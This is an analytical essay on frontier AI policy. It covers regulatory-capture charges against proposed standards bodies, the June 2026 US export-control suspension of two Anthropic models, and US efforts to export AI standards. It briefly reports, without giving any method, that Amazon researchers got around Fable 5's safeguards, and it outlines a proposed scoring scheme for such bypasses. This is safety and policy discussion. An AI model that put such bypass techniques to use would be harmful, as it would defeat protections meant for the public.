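Outsiders can check the two theories' predictions without knowing what anyone privately believes. If the leading companies are shaping regulation to protect themselves, they should be drafting the tests, paying the examiner in a way that gives them influence over it, and holding enough board seats to control it. The new rules should also resemble what the companies already do, so that they spend little on compliance while newcomers bear the full cost. The table applies these predictions to FINRA and to the two bodies modelled on it.

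| Sign of capture | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies draft the rules or tests | Partly: FINRA writes rules, but most need SEC approval | Partly: the leading labs help at first | Yes: three companies are planning it |
| Companies pay the examiner | Yes | Mostly | Unclear |
| Companies control the board | No: public members outnumber industry members | No: independent experts hold most seats | Unclear |
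| Rules match what the leaders already do | Varies by rule | Partly: some labs already give the government early access | Yes: it would build on the founders' existing promises |

FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, according to techtrenches.dev, a technology blog that is very critical of Hassabis's plan. Regulatory fees from the member firms it oversees made up $958.8 million of this, or 59%. Fines brought in another $66 million, counted separately.

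This is less damaging than it sounds, because brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA and can't stay in business without paying its fees. The Standards Authority would be in a weaker position if its founders funded it voluntarily, because any of them could respond to an unwelcome test result by leaving and withdrawing its money.

FINRA's disciplinary record is more worrying. Andrew Tuch, a legal scholar at Washington University, reviewed all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had punished only 18 investment bankers, about three a year, and none for work on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch concluded that self-regulation of investment bankers had failed, techtrenches.dev reports.

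A low number of punishments can also mean that people behaved well or that courts and the SEC dealt with the worst cases. FINRA's main work is protecting ordinary investors from brokers, and Tuch's figures don't show that it does this badly. But an AI standards body would oversee a handful of rich companies whose work outsiders struggle to understand, and in that respect they are more like investment banks than local brokers.

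Tuch found an examiner that was too lenient with powerful firms, whereas Mistral fears one that is too hard on small firms. A standards body could make both mistakes, but they need different remedies. Government supervision can correct leniency towards the leaders, while small developers need a say in the rules. FINRA gives small and medium-sized firms some say by reserving board seats for them. Hassabis's plan includes open-source representatives, but not necessarily small developers that sell models.

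Control over the tests may matter more than control over the board. Hassabis wants the body to develop its first benchmarks "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and to create secret tests of its own only "eventually". There is a practical reason to consult the labs, since they know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but they could also steer the body towards dangers they already know how to handle. The blog's remedies are public funding and independent tests written before the body opens. The Straits Times reported that Hassabis, in his July plan, expected industry to provide most of the money so that the body could attract leading experts and afford the computing power for large-scale testing.

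Gomez's example of the rating agencies is a better warning about the White House accord than about FINRA. A company that wanted a high grade for its bonds could choose the agency most likely to give it one. The accord also lets each AI company choose its own auditor. In addition, aicentral.blog points out that the signatories already had the controls it sets out.

On these criteria, the charge of capture is strongest against the Standards Authority and the accord. It is weaker against the first step of Amodei's plan, which adds to what most leading companies were already doing.

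### What the companies say in reply

In August, a month before the essay, Amodei responded to David Sacks and other critics who had accused him of seeking regulatory capture. He wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, Fortune (2026) reported. In the same post, preserved by The Code, he pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold and that Anthropic has asked for tougher tests of frontier models than of weaker ones.

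This is a good point, and the details of SB 53 mostly support it. Amodei overstated it when he described smaller companies as completely exempt, because the law gives some of them light duties. But a company trying to burden Mistral would be unlikely to choose a law that doesn't cover it.

OpenAI has made a similar commitment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company asks Congress for mandatory requirements on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". It wants to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, and says the rules should not become a way to restrict open weights. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills in September, including some it had previously declined to support. If Congress limited the federal law as OpenAI proposes, that would answer much of Mistral's objection until Mistral reached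 the frontier.

Another reply is that people with less to gain have the same fears. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, who used to work at Google DeepMind, gave a similar warning days later. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic asks for too little, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he calls even the company's best safety practices woefully inadequate. The British government's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has also warned about the hacking capabilities of open-weight ones.

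Some of the outside experts are not fully separate from the companies. METR, the research group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative reports that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason to include evaluators other than the ones Anthropic prefers, but they don't make METR's findings wrong, and Hugging Face published its own account of the attack.

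Most critics of the plan have interests of their own. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible, and a slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* reports that the two companies are combining to sell "sovereign" AI, which keeps customers' data in their own country. Cohere was reportedly close to raising $2 billion to $3 billion in the month Gomez published his attack on the American labs.

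Several others who responded in Europe on 18 September also have a stake. Raphael Auphan's company, Proton, launched its AI assistant on open-weight models. Daniel Abbou leads an association of German AI companies. Roland Lescure is a minister in the French government, whose investment bank invested in Mistral. Kristian Kersting, by contrast, is a German academic computer scientist. Dismissing Amodei's argument because of his stake in Anthropic would mean dismissing most of his critics' arguments too.

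A safety rule can be worth having even if it helps the leading labs. Clinical trials are so expensive that they favour large drug companies, yet few people would want to buy untested medicines. A rule is best judged against others that offer the same protection. If a publicly funded test would find the same dangers as one that costs each developer $10 million, requiring the more expensive test protects the leaders without improving safety. The advantage to the leaders may be acceptable if no cheaper test works.

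### Motive and effect

Critics may never be able to prove what the companies really want. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. That is some evidence against his sincerity, but a person can fear a technology and still think his own company should have the money to build it.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He added that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. By that reasoning, protecting Anthropic's lead is a way to make AI safer, so even an internal memo about staying ahead of Mistral would not show whether he cared more about safety or about the lead.

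Karpf's solution, oversight backed by government penalties, does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in, and could later ask to leave, has much less power. The penalties matter even more if Amodei is insincere. If he is sincere, he loses little by giving the government that power, as his November proposals would do.

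The effects of a rule are much easier to test than the motives behind it. A standards body could publish how long each developer waits for a test, how often it fails and what it pays, grouped by company size. Regulators could track how many new developers reach the frontier each year and how far open-weight models lag behind it. In August, Ferguson said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If costs kept falling but new competitors stopped appearing after a testing law took effect, there would be good reason to suspect that the law was keeping them out.

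No such data exist yet, because no mandatory US testing regime is in force. Congress could require the body to collect them from its first day, and could make the rules expire on a set date unless legislators had seen the results and voted to renew them.

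## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models show?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market within hours, although no US law requires developers to pass a safety test. The episode matters to this dispute because one of the models had already been through the kind of government testing that the US-led proposals would make routine.

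### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

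The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the US government had also approved the release.

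Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and senior officials learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

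The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claim that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

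On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he announced that the controls of 12 June "are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

| What happened | Date | Days after 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 again | 26 June | 14 |
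| Commerce lifted the controls on both models | 30 June | 18 |
| The public could use Fable 5 again | 1 July | 19 |

The export controls lasted 18 days. The "two weeks" given in some news reports, such as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), is right only for Mythos 5 and its approved American users.

Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

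### Using a model as an export

Governments designed export controls for things that cross a border, such as machines, software and technical drawings. When someone abroad uses a closed model, only their request and the model's answer cross the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

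Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's own regulations let it require a single company, by private letter, to get a licence for exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign nationals of every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented.

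The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the three opinions were still on the department's website. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would hardly be needed if the department already had that power. The bill was waiting for the Senate as of the most recent account in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

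The government could argue that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign company could distil a copy from a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable form inside the United States as a controlled release, even though an expert can work backwards from it to the original code. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed for a cyberattack tool. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis was plausible on its face but doubted that it covered every foreign user.

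Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the law as unsettled.

Both the legal theory and the procedure were unusual. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a letter whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and that this kind of letter didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

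The four members also asked whether open-weight models had the same capability. Anthropic says that in its tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. If those tests are right, the order took a hosted model away from hundreds of millions of people while anyone could still download a Chinese model that could do the same. Lutnick could hardly have treated Kimi the same way, because the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation.

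### Évian and the "kill switch"

G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* gives a longer, slightly milder quotation, "in some regards strictly nationalist".

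Macron also made a commercial argument, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He still called for democracies to set standards for frontier models together in his closing remarks (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, published by the G7 Research Group). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was warmer towards Washington and praised its efforts to make companies act responsibly.

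Elsewhere in Europe, politicians and commentators used the term "kill switch" for Washington's ability to cut off foreigners who depend on American technology. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to the electricity supply and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as quoted in The Decoder.

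Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks many of these critics misread the order. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, and they seemed content when Americans lost access too. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order singled out foreigners because export law does. He found no other power the government could have used as quickly to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

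This argument is convincing about the shutdown on 12 June, but it fits the return of access less well. The organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June were American. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when to restore access for its other security partners, including the foreign ones. Some American partners were also waiting, so the delay does not prove a plan against Europe. But a European bank had to wait for a tool that some of its American counterparts were already using to find security flaws in their systems.

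Christakis agrees that Europe's dependence is real, but he warns against concluding that Europe would be better off without such models, because its hospitals and banks need them to fix their software before attackers strike. His argument also weighs against simply replacing American models with Mistral's, which are less capable.

### What passing a test would be worth

A pass from Hassabis's proposed standards body would not bind the Commerce Department. TechCentral notes that a determined administration could still use export controls outside the agreed process. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that Washington could use against any inconvenient company.

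Fable 5 shows that passing a government test might do little to protect a model from being shut down. The government helped test its safeguards before the launch and, by one account, approved the release, then stopped it three days later. Lutnick's department issued the order, and CAISI, which is part of that department, later tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

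The government doesn't always need an order to restrict a model, because a voluntary standard is much harder to refuse when the government can also block the product. President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow its voluntary process. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

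The episode also weakens Altman's offer of access for countries and companies that follow his forum's rules, since OpenAI cannot guarantee that the Commerce Department will allow that access.

European companies are not equally exposed to US decisions. A Berlin start-up that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight. Mistral lost nothing, and the shutdown helped advertise its models. But Mistral trains on American processors, whose export the US government also controls. If Mistral entered the US market under Hassabis's plan, it would also have to trust the US government to respect its test results, even though the government was able to overrule Anthropic's.

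### Could agreed tests or a promise have prevented it?

Supporters of a standards body reply that the June crisis happened because there were no agreed rules. They say that with a published protocol, everyone would have known in advance what Fable 5 had to pass, and the developer could have fixed later flaws through an orderly process.

The second half of that reply is the more convincing. Testers had already spent thousands of hours on Fable 5, and more tests before release might have missed the same flaw. What Anthropic and the government lacked was an agreed way to judge a flaw that somebody finds afterwards. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of getting around a model's safeguards on four points:

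- how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Amazon's method would score low on the first point if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. An outside body would have to do the scoring, since a developer has an incentive to call its own flaws minor. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. Given a low score, the government could have chosen a smaller remedy, setting a deadline for that fix and leaving the model running in the meantime.

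Lutnick could still have ignored the score. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the export-control power, for example by requiring published evidence and a right of appeal before the department blocks a model that has passed its tests. Rasser proposes a review agency with its own emergency powers, and wants allies to eventually recognise each other's reviews. But Congress might instead expand the power through the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the strongest legal objection to the June order in the government's favour.

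Washington could also promise its allies stable access, as Nick Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington. He considers the fear of a US cutoff overblown, because a government that wanted to coerce Europe could do so in ways less self-destructive than shutting down its own most profitable companies. But he says the fear still drives European policy and makes it harder for the United States to build an AI supply chain with its allies against China. He points out that the administration accepted similar reasoning in 2025, when it relaxed limits on Nvidia's sales to China to avoid handing the market to Huawei.

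So far Washington has not made the promise. At Évian the leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners writes that Viola went home without even an informal guarantee.

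A guarantee of access would be strongest in a treaty or statute, because a commerce secretary can easily withdraw a letter. An unconditional guarantee is unlikely, since no government would promise to keep a dangerous model running. The US government could more realistically promise allies equal treatment. They would lose access to a model only when Americans did, with notice and reasons, and would regain it at the same time. Under that promise, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but he would have had to explain why, and his list of 26 June would have had to include European defenders.

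## Is US standard-setting a way to sell American AI abroad?

The US government has not promised its allies lasting access to American AI, but it is trying hard to sell it to them. Some European critics see US-led standards as part of the sales effort. Their charge combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Standards written around American products make those products easier to sell.
- Americans offer access to their best models in return for following their standards.
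- American standards displace other countries' own rules.

Americans, including government officials, have said most openly that standards help sales. European critics more often write about dependence in general. IPS Journal's *Less hype, more power?* warns that European companies could end up tied to foreign AI systems "whose rules are made elsewhere", but it means the software that would run their businesses, not safety tests. France's AI and Digital Council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, comes closer to the claim about standards in its response to the June shutdown, which counted "the struggle to impose standards" among the digital world's often hidden power struggles.

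### What Washington has put in writing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Its stated aim is to have "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. It makes the secretary of state responsible for a "unified Federal Government strategy to promote the export of American AI technologies and standards".

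The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the United States must spread its AI systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world. It counts standards as part of the AI stack, along with hardware, models, software and applications. The government would offer the stack to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and agencies would help arrange deals that met US-approved security requirements and standards. Officials said they feared that countries would otherwise buy from America's rivals.

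The American AI Exports Program puts this policy into practice. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups to sell complete packages of AI products abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: chips and data centres, data tools, models, security and applications. Officials promote the chosen packages to foreign buyers and may give them priority for export licences and public finance. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, hoped the programme would base the next generation of AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the Department of Commerce (2026).

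The department received 78 applications. In November it chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The groups get government help finding customers but no guaranteed contracts. On 30 November the department was due to open a second route, for groups that form around a particular foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal requires.

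Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had expanded the programme in February at a summit in New Delhi. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, announced four additions:

- A National Champions Initiative would join partner countries' leading AI companies to the American stack.
- Public lenders, including the US Export-Import Bank and a new World Bank fund, would help developing countries pay for it.
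- A technology corps within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer agency, would help countries put American AI to use.
- A standards initiative would help AI agents from different makers work together securely.

The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that the corps would send up to 5,000 people abroad over five years, starting after the first sales under the exports programme. CAISI would lead the work on agent standards.

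The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the agent standards among its measures to speed up worldwide adoption of the American stack. Kratsios was more direct in a Fox News interview with Tanvi Ratna, calling standards "one of the fastest ways to drive global adoption".

The US government openly and repeatedly links exports to standards, but those standards are mostly about cybersecurity and how agents communicate. The call for export packages makes alignment with American cybersecurity standards one factor in the selection, and allows "comparable frameworks" that suit the buyer's market. None of this involves testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons before it is released. The order and the Action Plan also came almost a year before Amodei, Altman and Hassabis made their proposals.

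CAISI leads the work on agent standards, which the White House treats as export promotion, and under OpenAI's plans it would also evaluate frontier models for safety. With both jobs, it would have a reason to write safety tests that American exporters could easily pass. This is a weakness in the design, but it isn't evidence that CAISI has ever written such tests. Congress could reduce the risk by separating the two jobs, or by letting foreign institutes check the tests.

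Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States wanted to work with local technologies, data and languages "rather than imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in". That is hard to reconcile with an order to get American standards adopted worldwide, unless he meant that countries should choose them freely. He also rejected global governance of AI outright and argued that policies focused on speculative risks entrench incumbents. Mistral makes a similar argument about the American companies' safety proposals.

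### What a European company could do in the programme

Kratsios told Ratna that he wanted partners' best technologies included "wherever the American AI stack goes", but the rules that followed in April were narrower.

| What a European AI company might want | What the April rules allow |
|---|---|
| To lead a group | No, the lead company must be American |
| To supply data tools, security or applications | Yes |
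| To be the main hardware supplier | Only by special exception, in a package for its home country |
| To supply a closed model | Only by special exception, in a package for its home country |
| To have its open-weight model included | Yes, if a suitable American-owned company deploys, adapts and supports it |

Mistral might therefore supply a closed model for a package aimed at France, if the commerce secretary decided that this served the US national interest, but it could not supply the same model for Germany or India. However, an American company could apparently take a model whose weights Mistral had published and sell it in a package for any of those countries. Mistral's income from that sale would depend on its licence terms.

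This supports the charge that the programme exists mainly to sell American products, as its name suggests, but it doesn't show that Washington is trying to push Mistral out of the market. Proposals have a stronger case under the rules when a buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", which in AI chiefly means China. Brookings, a Washington think tank, took Kratsios's remarks on sovereignty as a sign that the administration was willing to adapt its offer to local needs.

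The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* argues that Washington would do better with a mix of American and allied products. The US think tank says allies have reason to fear that an entirely American system would increase their dependence. On that view, the United States could lose customers because of the limits on national champions.

### How a standard helps the companies it fits

A standard can favour a company without naming it. For example, a working group might base a standard for recording AI agents' actions on the records that one American company's agents already produce. That company would comply immediately. A European competitor might need eight months to rebuild its software, and until then a bank that requires the standard could buy only the American product.

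The European company might still lose the bank's business after catching up, because by then the bank will have trained its staff to use the American agent and connected it to its other systems. Switching would cost money even if the two products were equally good.

A common standard can also make it cheaper to leave a supplier. If every agent uses the same format for its records and messages, a bank can replace one agent without rebuilding everything around it. Companies can then compete more easily within the standard, but the standard itself becomes harder to change. It therefore matters a great deal who controls the next version and whether everyone may use it without paying.

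Safety tests modelled on existing products can even favour a newcomer. If testers give a model tools in a format that only American models know well, a European model may do worse at hacking tasks and look safer than it is.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli examine who wins when private bodies write international standards for products and accounting. They argue that everyone may gain from a common standard, but companies whose products already fit it gain more than those that have to switch. They attribute influence partly to hearing about a draft early, while it is still easy to change, and to having a national standards body that can speak for the whole industry.

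Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe and found that European companies tended to have more influence over product standards, because each European country's industry worked through a single national body. American companies had many competing bodies and often learned of proposals late. They were better placed in accounting, where the US system was more centralised.

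This research suggests that the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is riskier for Mistral than a slower international process. The three founders would know what was in a draft from the start, while other companies might not see it until it was nearly finished. A seat in the drafting group would help Mistral more than a right to comment at the end.

American authors make the commercial case openly. In *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, Pyzyk (2026) compares AI to the internet. The Pentagon paid for the internet's basic protocols, and for about three decades the US government had the final say over the directory that matches website names to numerical addresses. American companies built cloud computing, social media and business software on top of this system. Pyzyk expects the country that leads in AI standards to be best placed to profit from AI over the next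 30 years, and thinks the protocols that AI agents use to deal with each other will be the nearest equivalent to the internet's directory.

The success of American internet companies is weaker evidence than it looks that setting standards helps a country sell its technology abroad, because anyone could use the internet's protocols for free. European companies could build on them, and Chinese companies did so very successfully behind their government's controls. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, near Geneva, but American companies earned most of the money from it. Capital, a large home market and early customers probably mattered at least as much as the standards.

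According to Pyzyk's history, the Bush administration blocked a proposed .xxx ending for pornographic websites in the early 2000s. That one decision gave Russia and China an argument for moving control of the internet away from the United States, which gave up its formal role in 2016. Pyzyk worries that the Pentagon's attacks on Anthropic could damage trust in American AI standards in the same way. Fewer countries may adopt a government's standards if it uses them too obviously as a weapon.

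Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) write in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards can help its companies "retain an edge in global markets". They argue that if other countries adopted Chinese rules, Chinese developers would find it easier to export their models, while American developers would face extra costs and political dilemmas. One Chinese benchmark grades models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, so an American developer might have to choose between changing its model's answers about Taiwan and losing a sale.

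Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in multilateral talks instead of leaving them to China. But if a standard gives an advantage to the country that writes it, an American standard would give one to the United States and could put European companies at a disadvantage. Their article therefore supports the European objection, though they wrote it to encourage American leadership.

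Shared standards can still help exporters from every country. Suppose Mistral wants to sell in ten countries, each with its own safety test costing €2 million. One shared test would cost €2 million instead of €20 million. The company also has to adapt its product to the shared standard, so its gain is:

gain = €18 million − cost of adapting

Both sides can be right, because a US-led standard could help Mistral sell abroad and help its American competitors more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting the standard would earn each company €18 million before the cost of adapting to it. An American company whose existing practice closely resembles the standard might spend €1 million on adapting and gain €17 million. If Mistral had to spend €10 million, it would gain €8 million. If it had to spend €30 million, it would lose €12 million.

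### Access in return for following the rules

Altman's forum would offer access in exchange for compliance, though he presented it as a safety measure. According to ECO, he argued that the world cannot enjoy the benefits of AI without dealing with real threats.

A seller can have good reasons to set safety conditions. A laboratory supplier, for example, may refuse to ship dangerous chemicals to a customer without a secure store. The condition becomes leverage if the supplier insists on doing the inspection itself and turns away customers whose own inspectors are just as strict. A fair way to judge Altman's forum is to ask whether a country with equally strict rules and tests of its own could get the same access, which Altman has not said.

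He also did not propose that members buy only American models. A country could join the forum, follow its rules and still give its public contracts to Mistral. The deal would mainly help OpenAI keep foreign markets open to its products. Those markets matter a great deal. Kratsios says more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

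The US government has already used access to AI as leverage, though with chips rather than safety tests. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into tiers. Under it, Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states faced stricter limits on American AI chips than other EU members, despite being close US allies. The Trump administration cancelled the rule.

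The US administration's AI Action Plan calls for pressure on allies that don't copy US export controls. The tools could include secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The Atlantic Council argues that the administration sees allies mainly as "export destinations", and that Europe has promised to buy large amounts of American AI chips partly to avoid higher tariffs.

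However, Washington's actions suggest that it is not interested only in sales. It cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's best models in June, and it turned down a G7 testing group that might have reassured foreign buyers. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chip sales, restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

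These decisions are good evidence that security sometimes comes before sales, but they do not show that sales are unimportant. A seller that can refuse a customer has more influence than one that sells to everybody, and governments have long promoted and restricted arms exports at the same time.

Some Europeans would accept a bargain over access if it bound both sides. An essay from the Brussels university VUB recommends seeking guaranteed access, joint safety testing and emergency procedures that do not suddenly cut off allies. American models for European customers would run in European data centres. The essay argues that Washington would keep such a deal only if breaking it would harm the United States, so Europe should become harder to replace in the AI supply chain and win over the American labs, which need the European market. Under Altman's offer, by contrast, a member country would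 give up some freedom to set its own rules without a clear remedy if it lost access.

### Would American standards replace local rules?

Trump's 2025 order tasks the secretary of state with helping partner countries create regulations that suit the deployment of American AI systems, and with analysing foreign rules and technical barriers that could make American products less competitive. European AI rules could easily be included in that analysis.

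The Action Plan criticizes "burdensome regulations" promoted in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, and instructs US diplomats to argue for approaches that encourage innovation and reflect American values. The administration therefore wants lighter rules abroad. The United States has no binding federal safety law for frontier models to export. If US pressure displaced a European rule, the likely result would be a weaker rule or none, rather than an American safety test.

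The Atlantic Council notes that the EU is already moving to delay parts of its AI Act, and attributes this largely to a desire for economic growth that many governments share. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies, including Mistral, have also asked for lighter rules.

The companies' proposals differ in that they would add new standards. Altman warned that without international trust, countries would restrict AI separately and the market would fragment, according to ECO. In the summer, OpenAI argued for both safety and American competitiveness in a newsletter, *Keeping America out in front on AI*. It called AI "a national technology competing in a global market" and expressed hope that US standards would become a model for other democracies.

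In September, OpenAI gave European critics a better answer by promising neutral standards that each government could adopt or decline. As written, the promise protects local rules. It would be more convincing if a European institute could veto a test that favoured American products, or if a mixed group of countries chose the chair.

Mark Carney has compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which has no product to sell and whose members can reject its recommendations. Altman's forum would be led by the United States, home to the main AI suppliers, and could offer access to their models as a reward. Carney's version could answer much of the objection that standard-setting is a way to sell American AI if the forum wrote common tests and had no say over who got access to the models.

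Even a voluntary standard can become difficult to refuse. World Trade Organization rules press governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Those rules cover goods, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a model used over the internet. Buyers may create more pressure than trade law. If large banks everywhere asked for the same certificate, a separate European test would be an extra cost for every developer, and European companies might be the first to ask for it to be abolished.

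### Mensch's October essay

Arthur Mensch of Mistral made the broadest case against dependence in an essay published in October 2026 on LinkedIn and as a column in Le Monde. He was replying to Europeans who would leave frontier models to the United States and China. EU leaders had favoured a similar approach in September, building applications on foreign models, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*.

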